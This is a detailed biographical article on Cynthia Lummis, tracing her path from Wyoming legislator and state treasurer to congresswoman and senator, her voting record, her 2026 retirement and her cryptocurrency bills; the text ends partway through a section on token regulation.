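# Cynthia Lummis: Wyoming state treasurer, congresswoman and US senator

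## How did Lummis rise from a Wyoming ranch to Congress?

Cynthia Lummis (born 10 September 1954) is an American lawyer, rancher and Republican politician who has represented Wyoming in the US Senate since 3 January 2021. She previously served in the Wyoming House of Representatives (1979–1983 and 1985–1993) and the Wyoming Senate (1993–1995), as state treasurer for two terms (1999–2007), and in Wyoming's only seat in the US House (2009–2017). She is known nationally mainly for her work on digital assets (cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, and other tokens recorded on a shared electronic ledger). In June 2025 she introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish how they build and instruct their systems. She did not run again in 2026, and her term ends on 3 January 2027.

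Two procedural rules affect every bill Lummis has tried to pass in the Senate. First, the 100-member chamber passes bills by simple majority, but debate has no time limit. Supporters must end it with a separate vote called cloture, which takes 60 votes for most bills, though not for nominations or certain budget bills. Neither party has held 60 seats in recent years, so a sponsor nearly always needs votes from the other party. Second, a bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress. Someone must then reintroduce it and take it back through committee. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the same day as Lummis's term, so she will not be there to reintroduce her bills.

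### Ranch, law school and legislature

Lummis comes from a cattle ranch in Laramie County, as McFarland and Orr recount in *Lummis Announces She's Not Running For Re-Election* (2025). The county is in the southeastern corner of Wyoming and includes the state capital, Cheyenne. Her family had been in Wyoming since 1868. Her father, Doran Lummis, chaired the county Republican Party and sat on the county commission, and her brother Del also chaired the party. She earned a degree in animal science at the University of Wyoming in 1976 and another in biology in 1978.

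That November, at 24, she won a seat in the Wyoming House and became the youngest woman to have served in the legislature. During the campaign she met Alvin Wiederspahn, a Democrat who was also running. They married in 1983 and, though from opposite parties, are one of the few couples who have both served in that chamber. She won again in 1980, sat out the 1982 election, and returned to the House in January 1985, a few months before she finished her law degree at the same university.

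Laramie County then elected its state representatives as a group from a single ballot. In 1986 Lummis came third of 18 candidates and first among the Republicans, while Harriet Elizabeth Byrd, a Democrat, won the most votes. In 1992 Lummis ran for the state Senate seat Byrd then held and beat her by 372 votes out of about 6,500. In the House, Lummis had served on the Agriculture and Judiciary committees and chaired the Revenue Committee, which handles taxes and was the closest preparation the legislature offered for her later job as state treasurer.

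She left the state Senate after one term, citing family commitments. Jim Geringer, a Republican who had served with her in the legislature, won the governorship in 1994 and put her on his transition team. She then worked as his general counsel until early 1997. That December, Geringer fired the director of the Office of State Lands and Investments and named Lummis interim director, a job she held into 1998, according to the official biography in Voteview's *Cynthia M. Lummis*. The office manages land that Wyoming holds largely to benefit its schools and other public institutions, and leases it for grazing, drilling and mining. Mary Kay Hill, who worked with Lummis on the governor's staff, told McFarland and Orr that Lummis had also handled difficult state lands issues there.

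### The treasurer and the mineral money

Stan Smith, state treasurer for four terms, retired in 1998 and appeared beside Lummis when she opened her campaign to succeed him. She had no primary opponent and won 63 percent of the vote in November. She ran unopposed in 2002.

Wyoming's treasurer safeguards and invests all the state's money, according to the Wyoming State Treasurer's Office's *FY2005 Annual Report* (2005). This includes the daily cash balance, a pool where towns and school districts can place short-term funds, and several permanent funds. The treasurer also returns unclaimed property to its owners and sits on the boards that oversee state loans, state land and public pensions. In 2001 the office had 18 full-time staff and used several outside investment firms.

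The largest of the permanent funds is the Permanent Wyoming Mineral Trust Fund. Simpson, Scott and Western describe its design and history in *The Pete Simpson Forum* (2014). Voters wrote it into the state constitution in 1974. It receives a tax of at least 1.5 percent on the value of the coal, oil, gas and other minerals that companies extract. The legislature may not spend the principal, but the investment income goes into the general fund every year, where legislators can spend it as needed. Coal and gas run out or lose their buyers, so the fund turns some of that one-time wealth into lasting income. It could hold only bonds and similar securities until 1996, when voters allowed the state to buy stocks too. By August 2024 it had reached $12.1 billion, according to the Cowboy State Daily guest column *Permanent Mineral Trust Fund Saved Wyoming* (2026).

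Lummis took office in January 1999 with the state facing a projected deficit of $200 million, and she looked to the state's investments for more money. One early step was an accounting change that included a higher interest rate on roughly $100 million the state kept in Wyoming banks. The change is usually credited with cutting that year's expected deficit by more than $5 million. The Wyoming State Treasurer's Office lists about $93 million in such deposits for 1999, and a rate that rose from 4.48 percent in April to 5.14 percent in July. An extra 0.66 percentage points on $93 million comes to about $0.6 million a year, so if the $5 million figure is right, most of it must have come from the rest of the accounting change. Lummis also could not set the rate alone, since that power belonged to a board of the state's five top elected officials.

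Her larger plan, which she presented that summer, was to raise the yield on $2.6 billion in permanent funds by one percentage point, which would give the state another $26 million a year without a new tax. State law capped stocks at 25 percent of the portfolio, and Lummis wanted the legislature to lift the cap so that the state could eventually hold half the money in stocks and half in bonds and cash (Casper Star-Tribune, 1999). She reasoned that stocks earn more over long periods. Moving a quarter of the portfolio from bonds into stocks would add one point to the overall return only if stocks beat bonds by four points a year. Her package had other parts, so the required gap was somewhat smaller, but the plan still depended on stocks outperforming bonds. She openly credited Smith, who had lobbied for years for wider investment powers, and told the paper, "The tough work already has been done."

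Legislators agreed in 2000 and raised the cap to 55 percent. Lummis then moved slowly, which turned out well because stocks fell hard over the next two years. The Wyoming State Treasurer's Office's *Wyoming State Government Annual Report 2001* (2001) puts the share of the permanent funds in stocks at only 13.55 percent in mid-2001. By mid-2005 the Mineral Trust Fund had 30 percent in stocks, and the target was 50 percent by the time she left office.

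The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the plan earned its extra point. Realized yield, which counts only the interest, dividends and gains that the state has actually collected, fell from 6.20 percent in fiscal 2001 to 4.09 percent in fiscal 2005, but interest rates also fell steeply between those years, which would have lowered the yield of any portfolio full of bonds. Total return against the office's own benchmark, a blend of market indexes, is a fairer test. The state beat the benchmark in fiscal 2001 (8.43 percent against 7.93) and in fiscal 2005 (7.69 against 6.66). Over the five years to June 2005, though, the Wyoming State Treasurer's Office reported a return of 6.08 percent a year against 6.09 for the benchmark, which is sound and about what other investors with the same mix of assets earned.

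The state's finances improved far more than its investment returns did. By 2004 the projected deficit of 1999 had become a projected surplus of $1.2 billion, and Lummis's annual report for fiscal 2005 forecast nearly $2 billion for the following year. The same report shows that most of the money came from minerals. Each ten-cent rise in the price of a thousand cubic feet of natural gas added $19.7 million to state revenue, so a rise of about 13 cents would bring in as much as the $26 million she had hoped to get from better investing. The Mineral Trust Fund passed $2 billion for the first time in 2003 and stood at $2.47 billion in June 2005. Its principal grew by $220 million in that last year, all of it from mineral taxes and legislative appropriations, and half from natural gas alone. Investment earnings went to the general fund instead.

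While running for Congress in October 2008, Lummis claimed to be the person responsible for the increase in Wyoming's investments during her time as treasurer. Governor Dave Freudenthal replied that no one person could take credit for it. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he was a Democrat, the election was less than two weeks away, and Lummis had chaired his Republican opponent's campaign in 2006. Still, judging by her own office's reports, he was mostly right. Lummis deserves credit for patiently pushing the state toward stocks, but the legislature had to change the law first, Smith had already done preparatory work, and a gas boom supplied most of the new money.

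In April 2001, Lummis disclosed a conflict of interest arising from her role as treasurer of the Arp and Hammond Hardware Company. She said the conflict had existed since December 2000, but another document listed its start as April 2000. Lummis insisted that the other document was wrong.

### Two tries for Washington

State law limited the treasurer to two terms. The Wyoming Supreme Court had struck down term limits for legislators, which might have given Lummis grounds to sue, but she did not and left office in January 2007. By that June, the treasurer's office was managing $9.4 billion outside the pension funds.

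A Senate seat opened the same month. Craig Thomas, one of Wyoming's two Republican senators, died on 4 June 2007, and eight days later Lummis announced that she wanted the appointment. Wyoming's procedure required the governor to choose from three names put forward by the late senator's party. In the final Republican vote, Tom Sansonetti received 58 votes, John Barrasso 56 and Lummis 44, which gave her the third place on the list. Governor Freudenthal, whose opponent she had backed the year before, chose Barrasso. Barrasso is still in the Senate and has been Lummis's senior colleague there since 2021.

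Her next chance came within months, when Barbara Cubin, the Republican who held the at-large House seat, decided to retire. Cubin had beaten the Democrat Gary Trauner by only about half a percentage point in 2006. Lummis entered the race on 2 January 2008. Her main rival for the nomination was Mark Gordon, a rancher who had never held office but later became governor. Gordon put more than $1.1 million of his own money into the primary, according to Roll Call's *Lummis Declared Winner in Wyoming Primary* (2008), and lost by about 33,100 votes to 26,800.

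Trauner, an internet entrepreneur, ran again for the Democrats, who thought they could win this time. They tried to tie Lummis to Cubin, the unpopular incumbent, by circulating the label "Cubin 2.0". Lummis told the Jackson Hole News and Guide that "Cynthia Lummis is Cynthia Lummis" and that she resembled Cubin about as much as Trauner resembled Eliot Spitzer, another Democrat from New York, who had just resigned as the state's governor in a scandal. Trauner slightly outspent her, but she won with 131,244 votes (52.6 percent) to his 106,758 (42.8 percent). Most of the remaining votes went to a Libertarian.

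That was comfortable but not dominant for a Republican in Wyoming. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate, drew almost 34,000 more votes than she did on the same day. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statewide Candidates Official Summary* (2008) shows that Lummis lost Laramie County, her home, by about 2,200 votes. She never had another close race for the House, winning 70 percent of the vote in 2010 and more than 68 percent in 2012 and 2014.

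### Eight years in the House

Lummis's committees dealt with matters important to Wyoming's economy. She began on the Agriculture Committee, where no Wyoming representative had sat since 1941, and on Natural Resources, which deals with federal land and the mining, drilling and grazing on it. The federal government owns nearly half of Wyoming. In 2011 she moved to Appropriations, the committee that writes the annual spending bills, and became vice chair of its subcommittee for agriculture, rural development and the Food and Drug Administration. She left Appropriations in 2013, saying that she had asked to leave and had not been removed in a purge of hard-line conservatives. That year she became chair of the Science Committee's Energy Subcommittee, which oversees federal energy research. In a 2012 campaign debate, she had called climate change "not settled science".

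Lummis served as spokesperson for the Congressional Western Caucus, a group that advocates for rural and resource-producing states, before becoming its vice chair in 2011. She also co-chaired the Congressional Caucus for Women's Issues with the Democrat Gwen Moore.

On spending she was among the stricter members. She voted against the 2009 economic stimulus and the Affordable Care Act, and said that House Democrats had a "cocaine-like addiction" to spending. She opposed the relief bill for victims of Hurricane Sandy too. The victims deserved the money, in her view, but Congress should have cut something else to pay for it. (She was also, from 2013, an owner of Bitcoin, which few people in Congress had then heard of.)

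Her record on social issues is mixed. As a state legislator she co-sponsored a bill to let Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pay for an abortion when the mother's life was at risk. In the 1990s she said that abortion was a sin but should not be illegal, because people could judge their own circumstances better than the state. By 2015 she was co-sponsoring a bill to cut off federal money for Planned Parenthood, and the National Right to Life Committee gave her House record a perfect score. Her support for the Equal Rights Amendment, the proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women, hardly changed. In 1979 she said it was important to her that the measure not be rescinded, and in 2015 she and Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, led a new attempt to pass it.

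Lummis's sharpest conflict with Republican leaders came in 2015, over trade. That year she helped found the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of the chamber's most conservative Republicans formed to press the leadership from the right, and for a time she was its only woman. She also belonged to the whip team, which counts votes for the leadership and persuades members to follow the party line. In June, Republican leaders wanted to give President Barack Obama the authority to negotiate a trade agreement with Pacific countries and bring it to Congress for a single vote without amendments. Lummis and two other whips, Steve Pearce and Trent Franks, voted against them, and the leadership dropped all three from the team. Lummis said she had known the consequences and did not regret her vote.

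Despite her other rebellions, Lummis supported Speaker John Boehner when the Freedom Caucus pushed him out in autumn 2015, and she then welcomed Paul Ryan's election in his place. On 12 November 2015, two weeks after Ryan took over, she announced that she would not run in 2016. Liz Cheney won the seat, and Lummis left the House on 3 January 2017 after four terms.

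## What has Lummis done in the Senate, and why is she leaving after one term?

### Ranching, and a way back

Lummis hoped to run the Interior Department, which manages most of the federal land in Wyoming, after she left the House. Donald Trump considered her while she was working on his presidential transition team, according to Roll Call's *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026*, but he picked Ryan Zinke, a congressman from Montana. Lummis tried again when Zinke left two years later, but Trump promoted Zinke's deputy, David Bernhardt.

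Meanwhile, she had gone home and was running the family's cattle ranches and Sweetgrass, a property development in Laramie County, with her brother and sister, according to *About Cynthia*, from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis. She thought about running for governor in 2018 but instead endorsed Sam Galeotos, a businessman. Mark Gordon, the rancher she had beaten for the House nomination ten years earlier, won.

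Mike Enzi's decision to retire from the US Senate gave her a better opening, and she filed for his seat on 20 June 2019. Nine other Republicans ran against her, according to the Associated Press' *US senator from Wyoming won't seek reelection in 2026 in Republican stronghold* (2025). None was as well known. She won the primary with 59.7 percent of the vote, according to the Cook Political Report's *Wyoming Senate 2026*. In November 2020 she beat the Democrat, an ecologist named Merav Ben-David, by about 73 percent to 27. She had raised $3.0 million to Ben-David's $560,000.

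Lummis became the first woman to represent Wyoming in the Senate, 151 years after the territory gave women the vote. She and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, later tried to name a federal building in Cheyenne after Louisa Swain, the Wyoming woman usually credited as the first to vote in the United States.

### Three committees and two gavels

Senators do most of their detailed work on bills in committee. Lummis has sat on the same three since 2021.

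Lummis sits on the Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee, which oversees banks, securities markets and federal housing policy. She chairs its first Subcommittee on Digital Assets, where she does most of her cryptocurrency work. She also sits on the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, which covers the Department of Transportation, NASA, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to LegisLetter's *Cynthia Lummis*. She is not a chair there, but she serves on subcommittees that deal with manufacturing and science, consumer protection and data privacy, and telecommunications.

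Her third committee, Environment and Public Works, handles highways and water projects and oversees the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers. A Wyoming member has sat on it in 22 of the last 24 Congresses, according to *Committee Assignments*, from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis. She chairs its Subcommittee on Clean Air, Climate, and Nuclear Innovation and Safety, an unusual post for someone who had questioned climate science. The majority party fills these chairs, and Republicans were in the minority for her first four years, so she has held both chairs only since 2025.

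She also chairs the Senate Western Caucus. It cannot write bills, but it lets western senators press the administration together. In early December 2025, according to NOTUS's *Cynthia Lummis Won't Seek a Second Term in the Senate*, the caucus brought lawmakers and Trump officials to Las Vegas to discuss reshaping the agencies that manage federal land. When Trump nominated Steve Pearce to run the largest of those agencies, the Bureau of Land Management, her office issued a statement applauding the choice. Pearce was one of the two whips who lost their posts alongside her in the 2015 trade fight.

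On 12 December 2025, Lummis stood with Trump at the White House as he signed a resolution canceling a federal land plan for the area around Buffalo, Wyoming. The plan had ended new federal coal leasing in the state's biggest coal field. Congress can overturn a recent agency rule this way without the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, so Wyoming's delegation did not need Democratic votes.

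### With Trump, mostly

Lummis "has consistently sided with President Donald Trump on policy matters," according to WyoFile's *Sen. Cynthia Lummis won't seek reelection in 2026*. That fairly summarizes her voting but omits one of her most surprising votes.

On 6 January 2021, three days after Lummis took office, Congress met to count the electoral votes from the 2020 presidential election, which Trump had lost to Joe Biden. Under the rules at the time, one representative and one senator could together object to a state's votes and force each chamber to vote on them, but the votes could be rejected only if both chambers agreed. A pro-Trump crowd broke into the Capitol and interrupted the count. When the senators returned, Lummis voted to accept Arizona's result but to reject Pennsylvania's. Zahn reports in *Sen. Lummis announces she will not seek reelection in 2026* that seven senators, all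 Republicans, voted to reject Pennsylvania's result and 92 voted to accept it.

Biden would still have won without Pennsylvania's 20 electoral votes, since he had 306 and needed 270. But Lummis had voted to throw out an entire state's presidential votes, which most of her Republican colleagues would not do. In 2025 it emerged that the FBI had obtained phone data on her and seven other Republican senators, covering 4 to 7 January 2021. Zahn suggests a possible link to her vote but notes that the FBI document gives no reason for the bureau's interest.

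The following month she voted to acquit Trump in his second impeachment trial, on a charge of inciting the attack. Liz Cheney, who had succeeded Lummis in the House, had voted to impeach him. Fifty-seven senators voted to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds.

On spending, Lummis voted much as she had in the House. She opposed Biden's 2021 pandemic relief package, though she supported extending emergency loans to small businesses. In 2022 she was one of 11 senators to oppose the PACT Act, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. She later voted for Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the Senate 51–50 with the vice president breaking the tie. She also co-sponsored two laws enacted that year. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to post intimate images of people without their consent, and the Laken Riley Act lets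 states sue the federal government over alleged failures in immigration enforcement.

Lummis's support for the Respect for Marriage Act, which protected same-sex marriage, was a surprise given her record in the House. There she had voted to keep the ban on openly gay people serving in the military and co-sponsored a bill to make federal recognition of a marriage depend on the law of the couple's home state. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organization, scored her at zero throughout her time in the House. In November 2022 she was one of 12 Republican senators who voted to advance the act, and on 29 November she voted for its final passage. Democrats held 50 seats and needed at least ten Republicans for cloture, so the bill depended on Republican votes like hers.

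The act requires the federal government to recognize any same-sex marriage that was valid where it took place, and requires each state to honor marriages from the others. Lummis said she was guided by the Wyoming constitution and by protection for the religious liberty of citizens and faith-based organizations. The act partly fits her earlier view that marriage was a matter for the states, because it does not require a state to issue licenses to same-sex couples. But she had changed her position on states that refuse to honor marriages from elsewhere, since she had previously wanted Washington to defer to them and the act overrides them.

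Lummis changed her position on free speech. In 2023 she and Rand Paul of Kentucky sponsored a bill to stop federal officials from directing online platforms to censor lawful speech. Two years later Brendan Carr, the Republican chair of the FCC, suggested that ABC could lose its broadcast license over comments by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended Kimmel's show, and Lummis defended the suspension. She said a license was a privilege and that she had once thought there should be almost no checks on the First Amendment, but "I don't feel that way anymore." She said the culture had changed and extreme rhetoric was exposing politicians to threats and shootings. That is a real concern, but Carr's pressure on ABC was similar to the federal pressure on online platforms that her 2023 bill was meant to stop.

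### The diesel mechanic

The case of Troy Lake shows how Lummis works for a constituent and how far she will go to oppose a federal rule she dislikes. Modern diesel trucks have filters that trap soot, systems that break down nitrogen oxides, and sensors that can cut engine power if either fails. Some owners pay mechanics to "delete" this equipment, which is illegal under the Clean Air Act. Lake, a Wyoming mechanic, pleaded guilty to disabling the monitoring systems on commercial vehicles and began a 12-month federal sentence on 5 December 2024, according to WyoFile's *Lummis touts One Big Beautiful Bill, digital assets* (2026).

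Lummis took up Lake's cause and introduced a bill to legalize deletes. Trump pardoned Lake on 7 November 2025, and McFarland and Orr report that Lummis phoned him with the news. By then he had moved from a Colorado prison to home confinement, and his one-year sentence was within about four weeks of ending. The pardon shortened his punishment only slightly, but it relieved him of the lasting consequences of a felony conviction.

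The argument for changing the rules is strongest in places like Wyoming, where a truck that loses power on a winter highway can endanger its driver. Lummis, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for clean air, said in February 2026 that Lake was working with her office on changes to EPA rules that would protect the air and still let vehicles run well in the cold. Her bill goes much further. It would also let truckers in mild weather remove working equipment, and people living near busy roads would breathe the extra soot and nitrogen oxides.

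Lummis remained loyal to Trump even though she faced no further election, no longer needed his endorsement and had little to gain personally from defending him. In September 2026 she blocked a Senate resolution criticizing TV ads that his administration had paid for with public money. She argued that the ads, which resembled campaign spots, were no different from earlier administrations' public service announcements (Mullen, 2026, *Lummis blocks Senate resolution criticizing Trump's taxpayer-funded TV ads*).

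### "A sprinter in a marathon"

For most of 2025 Lummis looked certain to run again. She told the local press in March that she was "gearing up" for a campaign, and Trump endorsed her the same month. By September six fellow senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, supported her. But on 19 December, a week after the White House signing, she announced that she would not run.

She was 71 and said she lacked the stamina for a second term, which would have lasted until she was 78. During the autumn's "difficult, exhausting session weeks," she had concluded that she did not have six more years in her. "I am a devout legislator," she wrote, "but I feel like a sprinter in a marathon."

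The Senate's workload was heavy. Trump had pressed Congress to finish his tax bill by 4 July, and Democrats forced hundreds of votes on his nominees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cynthia Lummis becomes 11th senator to walk away from upper chamber* (2025). Democrats could not defeat the nominees, but they could use up floor time by insisting on votes. Lummis's departure also has no obvious political explanation. She had the president's backing in a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1970, so she was probably not leaving to avoid defeat.

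The tributes came mainly from Republicans and old friends and were warm, as retirement tributes usually are. Mary Kay Hill, her former colleague on the governor's staff, told McFarland and Orr that Lummis had developed a "singular" expertise in cryptocurrency law while still helping Wyoming residents who had trouble with federal agencies. Rob Wallace, a former senior Interior official who had known her for more than 40 years, called her a "happy warrior" who went out of her way not to make enemies. Former governor Jim Geringer said she was not given to rhetoric, though her remarks about House Democrats and spending suggest otherwise. SweetwaterNOW's *Lummis Won't Seek Re-Election in 2026* quoted John Barrasso as saying he would miss her "infectious energy and iconic laugh".

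Lummis promised to put all her energy in 2026 into getting important bills to Trump's desk. Her top priority, a cryptocurrency bill, failed in the Senate in September, and she blamed Democrats for changing their demands, according to the Associated Press' *Lummis blasts Democrats after Senate blocks cryptocurrency regulation she long touted* (2026).

On 16 February, Lummis addressed the Wyoming Legislature in Cheyenne for the last time as a member of Congress. According to WyoFile, she praised the tax law and called the appetite for artificial intelligence "insatiable." She noted that Microsoft and Meta already had data centers near Cheyenne and that Wyoming exported 12 times as much energy as it used. She hoped that technology and digital asset companies would give young people a reason to stay. As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have given a farewell speech in the Senate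 or said what she will do next.

### Hageman takes the seat

Harriet Hageman, who held Wyoming's at-large House seat, entered the race four days after Lummis withdrew. She had won that seat after defeating Cheney in the 2022 Republican primary. Trump endorsed her at once, and Lummis endorsed her in January. Hageman won the August primary with 64.9 percent of the vote, and Sam Mead came second with 27.8 percent. Lummis had managed his grandmother Mary Mead's 1990 campaign for governor.

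The Democratic nominee was James W. Byrd, a former state representative whose mother, Harriet Elizabeth Byrd, had lost the 1992 state Senate race to Lummis. Hageman defeated him on 3 November 2026 by 122,174 votes to 65,105, or 64.9 percent to 34.6. Her share was eight points below Lummis's in 2020, and his was the highest for a Democrat in a US Senate race in Wyoming since 1996. Hageman takes over from Lummis on 3 January 2027.

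## How did Lummis become a leading author of cryptocurrency law, and what has passed?

Lummis has sponsored or cosponsored bills on most parts of digital asset law, from the tax on small purchases to a national Bitcoin stockpile. The only major one that has become law is the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar). Another senator was its lead sponsor, though Lummis had worked on the subject since 2022.

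### A treasurer's case for Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no government or company issues. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared ledger of who holds which coins, and the software they run limits the supply to 21 million. Lummis bought her first Bitcoin in 2013 on her son-in-law's advice. The price that year peaked at about $1,200 a coin.

Lummis explained Bitcoin's appeal to ABC News in November 2020, just after winning her Senate seat. She said she had invested Wyoming's permanent funds as state treasurer and was "always looking for a good store of value", meaning an asset that keeps its purchasing power. She saw Bitcoin as one because nobody can print more of it, whereas inflation erodes the dollar.

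But Bitcoin's price also depends on demand, which swings wildly. The coin lost about three-quarters of its value in the year after November 2021. It traded at $56,799 on 3 December 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026), less than half its October 2025 peak. Anyone who has held it since 2013 has still done extremely well. But it pays no interest or dividends, so it would have been an odd fit for Wyoming's Mineral Trust Fund, which has to produce income every year.

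Lummis was the first senator known to own cryptocurrency, and her holdings were worth at least $230,000 in 2021. That August she bought between $50,001 and $100,000 more, the range she reported. The STOCK Act, a 2012 law against insider trading in Congress, gave her 45 days to disclose the purchase, and she missed the deadline by about a week. Her office blamed a filing error. The usual penalty for this minor lapse is $200. Her legislation raises a more lasting concern because she has written bills that could increase the price of an asset she owns, though congressional ethics rules generally allow this.

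Starting in 2018, while Lummis was out of office, Wyoming's legislature exempted some tokens from state securities rules, defined digital assets as property, and created a new type of bank that could hold these assets for customers but could not lend out customers' deposits. These laws gave Lummis a model, but she also saw the limits of what a state could do alone in January 2023, when the Federal Reserve refused one of the new banks, Custodia, the account it needed to use the national payment system directly.

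Lummis's first big fight over cryptocurrency in Washington came in August 2021. The Senate's infrastructure bill required cryptocurrency "brokers" to report customers' trades to the tax authorities, and defined "broker" so loosely that the rule might have covered people who only run a network's computers or write its software. Lummis, the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden and the Pennsylvania Republican Pat Toomey tried to narrow the definition. They needed every senator's consent to change the bill so late, and Richard Shelby of Alabama objected because of a dispute over military spending.

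### One framework for everything

In June 2022, Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Responsible Financial Innovation Act, which tried to settle most of the open questions about cryptocurrency law in one bill. It would have put most trading in digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises stocks and bonds. Stablecoin issuers would have had to fully back every token with safe assets. People who bought goods with cryptocurrency would have owed no tax on gains of up to $200 per purchase.

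The bill's main legal device was a category called the "ancillary asset". A start-up often raises money by selling investors a token that carries no share of its ownership or profits. The bill would have treated the fundraising deal as a securities transaction but the token as a commodity, provided that the company sent the SEC basic disclosures twice a year. People could then have traded the token on the open market under CFTC rules.

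Five months later, the exchange FTX collapsed after its managers had secretly passed customers' money to an affiliated trading firm. Lummis saw the collapse as an argument for her bill. She and Gillibrand reintroduced it in July 2023 with more protection for customers. It would have required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own and prove that they still held them. Neither version received a committee vote.

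Lummis had more success with a narrower measure in 2024. SEC staff had told companies holding cryptocurrency for customers to record it as a liability on their own balance sheets, which made the business very expensive for banks. She led the Senate effort to overturn the guidance, and the resolution passed 60–38 with Democratic support, but President Biden vetoed it. The SEC withdrew the guidance in January 2025, days after Trump returned to office.

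### A million bitcoins

Lummis announced her most ambitious bill at a Bitcoin conference in Nashville in July 2024. The BITCOIN Act would have the Treasury buy up to 200,000 bitcoins a year for five years and hold them for at least 20 years. The total of one million would be nearly 5 percent of all the bitcoins that can ever exist. She reintroduced the bill in March 2025 with the same target, but the new version would also let the government exceed one million with coins acquired in other ways, such as seizures from criminals.

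Lummis says the plan would not need new taxes or borrowing. Part of the money would come from the Federal Reserve's surplus and from the profits it normally pays to the Treasury. But the Fed stopped those regular payments in 2022, when it began to lose money, and must make up its losses before resuming them. Most of the funding would therefore have to come from changing how the government accounts for the nation's gold.

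The Fed holds certificates for the government's 261 million ounces of gold, valued at $42.22 an ounce, a price set by law in 1973, or about $11 billion in total. Under the bill, the Treasury would reissue the certificates at the market price and the Fed would pay it the difference. That difference would be more than $600 billion with gold at around $2,400 an ounce, its price when Lummis first introduced the bill. A million bitcoins would cost about $57 billion at the price of early December 2026, though buying on that scale would push the price up. The Fed's payment could easily cover the purchase, but the Fed would be creating new dollars for the Treasury to spend, which is close to what Lummis complains of when she says that the dollar inflates.

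She has also said that the reserve could halve the national debt in 20 years. The debt was about $36 trillion when she reintroduced the bill, so each of the million coins would have to be worth $18 million, more than 300 times the recent price. Bitcoin has risen by that much before, but from a very low price. A smaller reserve might still make a profit. A coin bought for roughly $65,000 in the week she introduced the original bill would now be worth about an eighth less.

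On 6 March 2025 Trump gave Lummis part of what she wanted by signing an executive order that created a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve from coins the government had already seized, then thought to number about 200,000. The order directed officials to look for ways to acquire more at no cost to taxpayers, but it did not require them to buy a million. A later president could revoke it, and Lummis's bill, which would have made the reserve permanent, has not passed.

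### The tax on a cup of coffee

US tax law treats cryptocurrency as property, so spending it counts as selling it, which discourages people from using it as currency. Someone who pays for a $50 dinner with Bitcoin they bought for $20 has a taxable gain of $30 and has to keep records to prove it.

In July 2025, after failing to get her tax provisions into Trump's tax and spending law, Lummis introduced them as a separate bill. It would exempt purchases of $300 or less, cap each taxpayer's exclusion at $5,000 a year, and adjust the limits for inflation. A similar exemption already covers exchange-rate gains of up to $200 per transaction when Americans spend foreign currency on a trip.

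Under the bill, people who earn new coins by running the network ("miners" and "stakers") would also pay income tax when they sell the coins, not when they receive them. The bill would close a loophole that lets cryptocurrency investors deduct a loss when they sell a coin and buy it back within 30 days, which stock investors cannot do. Congress's tax analysts estimated that the whole package would raise about $600 million over ten years, largely because of such provisions. It has not become law either.

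### Stablecoins, and a win

A stablecoin issuer sells a token for a dollar and promises to return the dollar on request. Until then, it can invest the money and keep the interest. The danger is that holders will all ask for their money at once if they suspect that the issuer's reserves are missing or risky, as can happen at a bank without deposit insurance.

Lummis and Gillibrand returned to stablecoins in April 2024 with a separate bill, which would have required full reserves and let state-chartered trust companies issue up to $10 billion in stablecoins. The following year Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the GENIUS Act, and both women co-sponsored it. The act requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and to publish the makeup of those reserves each month. If an issuer fails, token holders have first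 claim on the reserves. Issuers with up to $10 billion in tokens may choose state supervision if the state's rules are close enough to the federal ones.

Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 8 May 2025, when a cloture vote failed 48–49. After negotiators changed it, a second cloture vote succeeded on 19 May. Congress Docket's *Senate Roll Call 318* (2025) shows that 18 Democrats joined 50 Republicans to pass the bill on 17 June. The House passed it a month later, and Trump signed it on 18 July. Its main rules take effect by 18 January 2027, two weeks after Lummis leaves the Senate.

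Lummis deserves some credit for the final stablecoin bill, but it is hard to measure how much. She did not lead on it, and other members of Congress had worked on stablecoins for years. But she and Gillibrand had already shown that a Republican and a Democrat could agree on full reserves and a role for the states.

The act forbids issuers to pay interest on stablecoins, but an exchange can still offer rewards to customers whose tokens it holds. Banks fear that depositors will move their savings to earn those rewards. The American Bankers Association urged senators to close this gap in Lummis's next major bill, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senate adjourns with no vote on Clarity Act* (2026).

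### Who regulates a token?

That next bill was a market structure bill, which classifies digital assets as securities or commodities and determines which federal agency supervises their trading. The case of XRP, a token associated with the payments company Ripple, shows why people want such a bill.

The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, alleging that it had raised more than $1.3 billion by selling XRP without registering it as a security. The court applied a test from a 1946 Supreme Court decision about shares in an orange grove, under which a deal is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from someone else's work. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to hedge funds and other institutions met the test, because those buyers knew they were funding Ripple and expected its efforts to raise the price. She ruled that its anonymous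 sales on exchanges did not meet the test, because buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or another seller. Within weeks another judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction in a different case. Ripple eventually paid a $125 million penalty, and both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025.

So the same token could be part of a securities sale in one transaction but not in another, and it took nearly five years of litigation to establish that. If a token is instead classed as a commodity, the CFTC fully supervises trading in its futures, but can do little more than pursue fraud and manipulation when people buy and sell the token itself for immediate delivery. An exchange that handles only those immediate sales has no full-time federal market regulator.

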